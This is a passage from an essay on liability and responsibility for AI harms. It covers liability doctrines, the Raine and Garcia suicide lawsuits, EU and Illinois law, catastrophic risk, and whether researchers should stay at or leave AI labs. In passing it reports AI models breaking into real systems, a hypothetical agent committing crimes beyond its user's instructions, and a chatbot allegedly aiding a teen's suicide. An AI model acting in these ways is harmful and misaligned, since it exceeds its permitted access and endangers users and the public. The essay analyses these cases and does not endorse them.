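| Vicarious liability | The deployer pays because an employee, while doing her job, carelessly unblocked the fraudster's account |
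| Joint and several liability | The teacher collects her whole loss from the deployer, although the developer and the fraudster are liable too |

Joint and several liability applies only once a court has found more than one party liable, and it determines how much the victim can collect from each.

Even under strict product liability, the teacher would have to show that the model had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The second test usually means asking whether a safer design was possible, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless. Strict liability also exists mainly to compensate people for injuries and damaged property. The teacher lost only money, so she would probably need another rule, and courts are cautious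 about purely financial losses in negligence cases too.

Vicarious liability, which holds employers responsible for wrongs their employees commit at work, is hard to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user telling an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000. If the agent cheated customers to do it, treating the user like an employer would be difficult, because under the American definition that Kolt cites, an agent has to consent to act for someone else, and the law doesn't treat software as able to consent. Kolt also doubts that incentives and monitoring will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. That makes the comparison with employees less useful for preventing harm, but the case for making the user pay is no weaker, since the user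 still chose the goal and hoped to keep the profits.

### When the party most at fault is bankrupt

Suppose an AI system injures a hospital patient. A court sets damages at $10 million and finds the deployer 60% at fault, the developer 30%, and a contractor that tested the system 10%. The deployer is insolvent and can't pay anything.

Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share. The patient gets $3 million from the developer and $1 million from the contractor, and cannot recover the remaining $6 million. Under joint and several liability, she can demand the full $10 million from either solvent party, which can then ask the other solvent party to contribute. If they split the unpaid $6 million in proportion to their fault, the developer pays three quarters of it.

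| Amounts in $ million | Deployer | Developer | Contractor | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Joint and several | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Joint and several, with the developer also insolvent | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Some places mix the two. In California negligence cases, liability is joint for economic losses such as medical bills, but several for pain and suffering. If the patient's $10 million in damages were split equally between the two kinds, she would get all $5 million for economic losses and 40% of the $5 million for pain and suffering, for a total of $7 million.

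The defence of joint liability is that if the contractor didn't pay the $10 million, even though it was only 10% at fault, the patient would have to bear the deployer's share despite not being at fault at all. The contractor also chose to work with the deployer and could have checked its finances or bought insurance. This defence is less convincing for a volunteer who wrote a small piece of free software and had no say in who used it. Making her liable for everything could ruin her and still leave the patient with very little.

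### The Raines' case against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note. They attribute this to decisions at OpenAI. ChatGPT used to refuse outright to discuss self-harm, but according to the complaint, OpenAI changed this in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, and instructed ChatGPT to continue such conversations without encouraging self-harm.

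The complaint makes strict liability and negligence claims, each for both defective design and failure to warn. The range of defendants is unusual. Besides three OpenAI companies, the Raines are suing Sam Altman, ten unnamed employees who allegedly helped cut short the safety testing, and ten unnamed investors. An ordinary shareholder can lose only what they invested. To hold these investors liable for more, the complaint alleges that they pressed OpenAI to release the model early, knowing that this meant less testing. If the Raines can prove this, these investors would be in the same position as the investor in the fraud example who pressed the developer to skip its tests.

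OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

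Adam's history matters because a suicide has many causes, and a court will have to decide whether ChatGPT was one of them. But a pre-existing condition doesn't rule out other causes. The 100 referrals show that OpenAI had taken precautions, but they help its case less than they seem to, because they also show that its system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversations. OpenAI will also find it hard to persuade a jury that these conversations were unforeseeable if it had written instructions for handling them.

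What Adam Raine did at 16, in a mental health crisis, is also hard to treat as a free and informed choice that relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, made a similar complaint about the misuse defence, telling reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

The case is still at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a judge agreed to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, and the *Order Re* (2026) includes the Raines' suit among them. In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

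Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on a single day in October. The Florida Attorney General has also sued, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. One family's suit concerns a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's published rules didn't let users override its limits on copying protected text, but gave its guidance on medical advice less authority. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firmer safeguard. This is a good argument that a safer design was possible, although a strict ban on medical advice would also block many useful answers.

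### What the Garcia ruling decided

An earlier case gave the Raines some encouragement. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in Florida. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. At that stage of the case, the judge rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). She also accepted that Character.AI could be a product under product liability law, but only for defects in how the app worked, not for the ideas its characters expressed (George Mason University, 2026).

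The ruling also kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side, says Google remained a defendant because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that it gave Character.AI significant help and knew the dangers. The founders remained because of their personal involvement.

Section 230, a US law, often protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that it doesn't protect OpenAI, because OpenAI itself publishes what ChatGPT writes.

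The judge in Garcia's case had to assume that her allegations were true, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot caused her son's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle. A settlement can help a family sooner than a trial would, but it leaves no verdict on the companies' conduct. It also means that no higher court will review the judge's view that a chatbot can be a product.

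OpenAI is still contesting that view. In October, OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended some of their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

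This is the neutral-tool argument again, and it is stronger here than in the Raines' case because the gunman chose to kill other people. Much depends on what ChatGPT told him. Publishers of maps and chemistry textbooks aren't liable for most crimes their readers commit, but ChatGPT, unlike a textbook, can reply to someone who describes a plan.

A related dispute is whether AI companies have a duty to warn about threats their users make. Psychotherapists in California can have a duty to act when a patient makes a credible threat. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that the same standard shouldn't apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The argument has some merit because a therapist knows her patients, while a company that reported every alarming message from millions of strangers would invade many people's privacy and send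 the police after many harmless people. The argument would be much weaker if a company's staff had read the messages and found the threat credible.

### How contracts move liability down the chain

Companies also try to settle in advance who will pay. In the fraud example, the developer's contract with the deployer might cap what the developer owes at a year's fees. It might also include an indemnity, a promise by the deployer to reimburse the developer if the developer is sued over the chat product. The deployer's terms of use might forbid fraud and require the user to cover any losses he causes.

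The teacher never agreed to these contracts, so they can't take away her claim. If she wins £20,000 from the developer, the indemnity lets the developer recover it from the deployer, which can try to recover it from the user. But the user has probably vanished with the money, and the indemnity is worthless if the deployer is bankrupt. Such contracts often move the cost towards smaller companies that have less control over the model.

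Users are in a different position because they have accepted the terms. In the Raines' case, according to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI argued that Adam had violated its terms of service. But an American seller generally can't use a disclaimer to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer, and a child can usually cancel a contract. Terms of use can still be evidence of what a company warned people about, but they are weak evidence of care if the company knows many users ignore them.

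In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that warnings can shift responsibility onto users even without a lawsuit. Character.AI, for example, reminds its users that its characters aren't real people, but the reminder doesn't change the features that make them seem real. Maitra and colleagues accept that some users deserve blame, such as lawyers who cite invented cases in court. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI and found that denying responsibility was one of six ways institutions responded. They chose the cases for variety, so the study doesn't show how common such denials are.

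Legislators could base liability on who controlled the AI product. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would treat a deployer as the developer if it substantially changed an AI product, or intentionally misused the product against an express warranty and caused the harm by doing so. Otherwise the developer would be liable for defects in its own design.

### California bars one excuse

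Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the July break-in, OpenAI couldn't argue in its defense that its models had acted on their own.

AB 316 closes one possible responsibility gap, but it doesn't make anyone liable. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that somebody else was at fault. None of OpenAI's main defences in the Raines' case depends on ChatGPT having acted autonomously, so the law wouldn't affect them. It also doesn't stop a jury from shifting blame onto the victim, as some of the mock jurors did once they could no longer blame the AI.

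AB 316 applies to lawsuits, and criminal law may have its own gap. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an agent that goes beyond its user's lawful instructions and commits a crime by hiring people online who don't know what they are helping with. The user and the workers had no criminal intent, and a court can't convict software. Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where the harm is to the public at large. Strict liability is easier to defend when it makes a careful person pay for a harm than when it makes her a criminal. It's reasonable to require an owner who profits from an agent's work to pay compensation, but a courier who delivered a sealed parcel shouldn't get a criminal record for it.

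### The European Union treats software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. This settles by statute, for the EU, the question that OpenAI is contesting in Florida. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must have it in national law.

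The directive also makes a victim's case easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. These rules would have helped the lawyers in the Therac-25 case who couldn't get information about the programmer. Companies remain responsible for defects that come from their updates, or from a failure to supply security updates. They can't use a contract to exclude liability to a victim, and companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

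Manufacturers can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so failing to look for defects does not protect a developer.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model's weights as a hobby isn't liable under it. A company that builds those weights into a product it sells is liable for defects in them, which puts the duty on someone who can test the product and buy insurance. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives its weights away to attract customers for other services, because that may well count as commercial activity.

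The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the teacher.

### Bills that would limit liability

Some legislators want to protect developers from the largest claims. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most expensive and powerful, would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. PPC Land reports that OpenAI supported the bill and that critics thought it unusually permissive. The bill stalled in May, when the state Senate sent it back to a committee.

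Supporters of such a bill can argue that one enormous claim could destroy a careful company, and that developers will publish more about safety if they get legal protection in return. But the bill would have removed liability for negligence in the most harmful cases, so a developer could have owed millions for carelessly causing one death and nothing for carelessly causing a disaster. The protection would also have been least useful to companies whose staff say publicly that their work might kill everyone, because going ahead despite a known danger can count as recklessness rather than just negligence.

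The Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. It would require the largest developers to hire outside auditors and publish how they manage catastrophic risks (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). TechNet, an industry group, objected that there were no established national standards for such audits. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million, which is 0.6% of the revenue a company needs before the law applies to it. The bill says it gives private citizens no new right to sue, but that provision doesn't take away the claims they already have.

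### Whether paying settles the matter

A company that has paid everything it owes may feel that it has done its part, and this view has some merit. Courts exist partly to end disputes, and if nobody was at fault, compensation and an honest explanation may be all that anyone can fairly ask. Even a careless company that pays promptly and fixes its product has done much of what its victims need. If critics condemned it as harshly as a company that refused to pay, it would have less reason to make amends.

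But insurance shows that the party who pays for a harm need not be the one to blame for it. If a developer's insurer pays the patient the $10 million, the insurer has done nothing wrong, and the developer is as much to blame as before. It would be strange if paying from its own account removed the developer's blame, since a rich company could then buy permission to be careless by setting aside enough for damages.

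Compensation fulfills a duty to repair harm as far as money can, and it may be a reason to forgive. It doesn't replace an explanation, as the Therac-25 settlement showed. The Raines have asked for a court order requiring better safeguards for children, as well as damages. A company that wins in court or never pays hasn't necessarily behaved well. The law may not compensate the victim's kind of loss, or the company may have no assets.

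### Harms too large for any company to pay

Liability is supposed to make companies careful by charging them for the harm they do, but no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If a $1 billion precaution would remove the risk, a developer that thought only about money wouldn't take it, because it would spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of half that.

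Some people conclude that liability can't do much about catastrophes and that governments should set safety rules instead. Others think liability can still help, because executives and investors have a strong reason to avoid losing the whole company, and because many precautions against a catastrophe also prevent smaller harms that the company could afford to pay for. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a system does modest damage in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should be able to add punitive damages for the larger risk. The company would then pay for that risk while someone can still collect the money. Critics could reply that juries would be guessing at tiny probabilities, and that very large awards might stop companies from building useful systems that mostly benefit other people.

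Since 1957, American law has limited what the nuclear power industry must pay after an accident. In exchange, power companies must carry insurance, and all of them must now contribute if one has a serious accident. The insurance and contributions would together provide roughly $16 billion. A severe accident could cost far more, so the public still carries part of the risk, but victims would have a fund to draw on. The Illinois bill would have limited AI developers' liability without creating such a fund.

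Some AI researchers fear that an AI system could kill everyone, in which case nobody would be left to claim from a fund. The law of damages could influence that risk only beforehand, by making developers pay for accidents that people survive.

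## What AI developers owe: building, refusing, leaving and repairing

Courts award damages and people usually assign blame after a harm, but someone deciding whether to train, fund or work on a powerful model needs to know what to do beforehand. This is a question about forward-looking responsibility, and it can have an answer even if nobody has done anything wrong yet.

### Duties without blame

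The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of such duties in a 2006 article, using the example of clothing factories. People who sew cheap clothes often work long hours in dangerous buildings for little pay. Some factory owners break the law and deserve blame for it. But owners say they would lose orders if they paid more, brands say customers want low prices, and customers don't know who made their shirts. Young called this structural injustice, meaning a wrong that arises largely because many people follow accepted rules and pursue ordinary aims. On her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to such an injustice has a responsibility to work with others to change it, even if they aren't guilty of it.

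Nobody can work against every injustice they contribute to, so Young suggested four guides to how much a person should do. One is power, since a large retailer can demand better conditions and a single shopper can't. Another is privilege, because people who gain a lot from the system can usually change it without serious hardship. The third is interest, which gives even the factory workers some responsibility because they have the most reason to want change. The last is collective ability, since people who already belong to a union, a church or a student group can act together more easily than strangers.

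*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies Young's model to AI. Its main example is the people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for AI companies, often on short contracts and for barely enough to live on. Buddeberg also borrows the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people share a responsibility to notice problems and make sure somebody has the job of solving them. OpenAI's managers needed someone to do this before the Hugging Face break-in.

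One objection is that duties without blame let guilty people escape blame. Young thought we could criticise people who neglect a forward-looking duty but shouldn't blame them. Martha Nussbaum replied, in her foreword to Young's last book, that someone who ignores a duty this year is to blame next year for ignoring it. Otherwise people could ignore a duty forever and never be to blame. Nussbaum is right, and her point is compatible with most of Young's model, which Young meant to supplement ordinary blame, not replace it.

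Ordinary blame also fits AI developers better than it fits people who buy shirts, because only a few companies build the most powerful models and their leaders know a great deal about the dangers. Young's guides still help work out how much each person should do, but they can conflict, because the people with the most power over AI also profit most from carrying on.

### Whether the benefits justify the risk

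What developers should do depends partly on whether they should be building powerful AI at all. The most common justification for building it is that the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25%, but also promises a world without poverty or disease. Someone who expects that much good might accept a large risk to get it.

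The risks and benefits in this comparison are both guesses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The benefits are no easier to estimate, and executives who estimate both have a financial interest in the answer.

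We can still learn something from the calculation, especially if the alternative to building now is building later. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that powerful AI would prevent half of these deaths, so that each year of delay costs 30 million lives, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. Counting only those people, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

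30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.375%.

If another year of safety research cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million expected lives, while the delay would lose 30 million. But if the risk were only 0.1%, even removing it completely would save just 8 million, so waiting would be a mistake. People who think the danger is tiny can therefore consistently favour speed, but anyone who favours speed while accepting an estimate like Amodei's needs to explain why another year wouldn't help.

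In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he doesn't believe that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building it. He thinks waiting at least a few years would probably be better even for selfish people who care only about the near future. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else will build it anyway. If he is right, developers can't rely on the benefits alone to justify building it.

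Some developers add that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. NDTV compares this to spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't really test without going to space. The comparison is partly right, but test pilots volunteer, and a failed test flight doesn't kill everyone else. OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, finding its problems and fixing them in the next one also depends on people surviving those problems.

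### Risks that nobody agreed to

People put strangers at risk all the time without asking them, as drivers do with pedestrians. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair social system that works to the advantage of the person at risk. Driving more or less meets this condition, since pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and the legislators they elect set the speed limits.

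An AI developer largely decides for itself how much risk to take. It too could say that everyone will benefit from its work, but its shareholders will gain far more than the people who label its data. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living person. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew attention in September, made a similar complaint. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes him calling the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat.

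Since nobody could get the consent of eight billion people, some critics want a political decision instead. A public statement in 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support. When a reader asked Carlsmith, in the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, why he hadn't signed it, he answered that he wasn't sure how much public support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decision-making. That doubt is reasonable for safe technologies, but with a dangerous one, the bigger problem is that most of the people at risk can't vote in American elections. An agreement between many governments would come closer to consent than an American law, and much closer than a vote by a company's board.

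Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Someone who dies of cancer next year might have lived if developers had moved faster, and her complaint deserves some weight. But most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. A cancer patient may be entitled to risk her own life on an untested drug, but not to make her neighbours take it too.

A developer can delay superintelligence without withholding the models it already has. Evan Hubinger, despite his fears about extinction, has said that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. A company that stopped short of superintelligence could still help medical researchers a great deal.

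### Joining a company to make it safer

Some people think nobody should be building superintelligence yet, but they still have to decide what to do while companies try. Those who work for one of these companies can stay and improve safety, refuse particular tasks, leave and speak out, or organise with colleagues.

In late 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had once funded OpenAI, to help write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. He believes there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important role in this. He took the job anyway because he thought he was well placed to do it and wanted to see up close how companies develop AI. He also thinks the world is probably better with Anthropic than without it. Even if it isn't, he argues, someone can be right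 to work there as long as their own work does more good than harm.

One critic said that the post read like a complete case against working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could do more good by promoting an international treaty. Carlsmith had already considered working for restraint from outside. He thought people inside a company could promote restraint too, for example by getting the company to share evidence of danger or support regulation. But he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would badly damage its business, as slowing down might.

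Others questioned his decision to accept shares in Anthropic, because someone who works on safety may have to recommend a delay that would cost him a fortune. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but accepted the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security. Another Anthropic employee said they had never noticed financial worries when arguing for decisions that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

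The reader has a good point, since we don't let judges own shares in the companies whose cases they decide, however honest they are. Carlsmith mentions that companies could instead pay safety staff the same amount in cash. This would remove most of the conflict without pushing good researchers into better-paid work on making models more powerful.

Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race, whatever its competitors do. Readers asked how anyone would know when that time had come, and one quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director. Karnofsky said he would personally stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. His answer is sensible, but it leaves room to keep putting the decision off. Anyone who joins a company to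 make it safer should write down in advance what would make them leave, and show it to someone who doesn't work there.

### Refusing particular tasks

An employee can also stay but refuse some of the work. In 2018 nine engineers at Google refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed the feature. The same year, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the Maven contract.

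These successes didn't last. Palantir took over work on Maven, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. NDTV reports that the researcher Alex Turner has since left Google DeepMind because of a deal with the Pentagon that allowed "killer drones". The employees changed Google's behavior for several years, but may have had little effect on the Pentagon's capabilities.

Companies don't always welcome such objections. When OpenAI employees raised concerns about its Pentagon contracts, Sam Altman told them that they might approve of one military strike and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Decoder. Engineers can still choose what they work on, though Altman was right that they don't choose a country's wars. A refusal is most likely to succeed if the people refusing are hard to replace and the company could do without the task. Refusing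 is also easier to ask of someone than resigning, because they usually give up less.

### Leaving and speaking out

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Free Press Journal reports that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He switched to safety research a week before resigning, but still had what he called a "feeling of impending doom". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

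New York Magazine interviewed him for an October article about eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises the interviews. According to this summary, Coxon made up his mind because of a conversation about Anthropic's plans for the next year. Some of the people involved no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to come in time.

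Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular wrong. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried that it might later. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, so it's hard to argue that he left for the money. However, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that he still owned shares in OpenAI.

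Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. This is a little unfair, since Coxon called for AI companies to coordinate and suggested that they might have to stop improving their models for a while. People should also warn others of a danger even if they don't know how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports a more serious criticism from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who admired Coxon's courage but thought it irresponsible to predict armageddon. Even if Coxon is wrong about the future, he seems to have described his colleagues' beliefs accurately. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*.

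Two other researchers had left in the same week in February. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes the letter in which Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, warned that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had seen how hard it was to act on one's values. Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in the New York Times, where she objected to the company's plans for advertising. CNN (2026) quotes her warning that the technology might manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

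Hitzig's warning is the more useful of the two, because OpenAI could change its advertising plans and regulators could investigate them. Someone who leaves because of a danger that outsiders can't see should describe it to them in as much detail as the law and public safety allow.

Some of the people in New York Magazine's article had first tried to change their companies from inside. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, found that its leaders were very good at listening to people and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. He thinks AI companies take on a kind of moral debt by justifying dangerous work now with the good they will do once they are powerful. They can keep putting off that good for as long as they have a competitor. Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and Anthropic emphasised the dangers of letting somebody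 else win, but both companies concluded that they should keep building.

Huxiu also describes an essay in The Atlantic by David Robinson, who was responsible for the safety reports on twelve of OpenAI's releases. He thinks AI companies should work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He and his colleagues were so busy with each release that they had little time to think about such a change. His complaint is worrying because he had the sort of job that people take to make a company safer, though people who stayed might describe these companies more favourably.

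### Organising with colleagues

One person who refuses or resigns can rarely stop a large project, but employees acting together can. OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back as CEO in 2023 by threatening to leave, and they could make the same threat over a release they thought was too dangerous.

After Coxon resigned, some employees at several companies urged their executives to pause. The Straits Times describes a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it by asking people who were staying to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

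Suppose a company has 100 researchers working on a dangerous model and can't finish it with fewer than 80. Each researcher can correctly say that her refusal alone would change nothing, but 21 refusals would stop the project. Each could promise to refuse if at least 20 others do. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until enough people had signed, so that nobody would have to risk her job without enough others to stop the project.

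Researchers who think the project is wrong have a duty to try something like this, since it would require little of them and might work. They can't excuse themselves by saying they could do nothing alone if they never asked what their colleagues thought.

### Whether staying or leaving changed anything

Coxon's resignation had the most visible aftermath. Four days later Amodei published his call for companies to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. It's unclear how much of this Coxon caused, because the Hugging Face break-in and the staff letter in July had already alarmed people, and Amodei may have been planning his essay anyway. Sharma's warning in February had attracted far less attention. Hubinger and Samuel Marks also helped Coxon by publicly confirming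 much of what he said while they still worked at Anthropic.

Kokotajlo's departure had a smaller effect, but one that is easier to trace. OpenAI had told him he could keep his shares only if he signed an agreement not to criticise it. He refused. After journalists reported the practice in 2024, OpenAI dropped it and released other former employees from their agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. OpenAI could easily give way on this, but a demand to stop building AI would have been much harder to meet.

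It is harder to tell what people achieve by staying, since outsiders seldom hear about flaws fixed before a release. Joe Carlsmith works on Claude's constitution (Forethought, *Joe Carlsmith*), but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how different it would be without him. Leaving may also have hidden effects. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) points out that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. This could slow dangerous research, but it could just as easily slow safety research if the people leaving work on safety.

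The evidence is therefore too weak to show that everyone should stay or that everyone should leave. But someone whose work makes models more powerful needs a better reason to stay than someone whose work makes them safer, because if neither has any influence, the first has still added to the risk.

The safety researcher Paul Christiano took another approach and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that he also said the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That statement made it harder for OpenAI to use his name as reassurance. If after a year or two he can't point to any decision he changed, staying will be harder to justify.

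### After a harm

After a harm, a developer has further duties, whether or not it deserves blame. It should start by promptly telling the people harmed, which OpenAI failed to do in Australia. It should also tell other companies that run similar systems. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about mistakes and near misses, and aviation regulators generally don't penalise pilots who promptly report an accidental violation. A similar system for AI could stop one company from repeating another's mistake.

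The developer should then explain what its staff decided as well as what the model did. Buddeberg thinks responsibility includes giving the people affected reasons they can understand and question. She admits that when nobody understands how an AI reached a result, nobody can justify the result itself, but people can still explain why they used the system. In the hospital example, the directors may not be able to explain how the model found a way into the hospital's computers, but they can explain why they didn't wait three months.

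Compensation may have to go beyond what the law requires. The retired teacher might get nothing from a court because she lost only money, but a deployer that ignored a month of complaints about the fraudster should repay her anyway, without demanding her silence in return. If several companies contributed to a harm, one of them can pay the victim first and argue with the others afterwards.

Finally, the developer should change whatever went wrong and let someone else check. After their models broke into real systems this summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests to add monitoring and other precautions. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident involving Claude. Either the company's first review had missed it or its new precautions had failed, and in both cases outsiders have good reason not to rely on its word. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded an independent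 auditor called AVERI because he doesn't think companies should assess their own work.

### What each person should do

How much someone should do depends on their power and knowledge, which don't always go together. A safety researcher may understand a danger better than her chief executive but have no authority to delay a release. She should make sure the chief executive knows about the danger, and the chief executive should make it easy for her to report it. The table applies this to six common roles.

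| Role | Power | Knowledge | Strongest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
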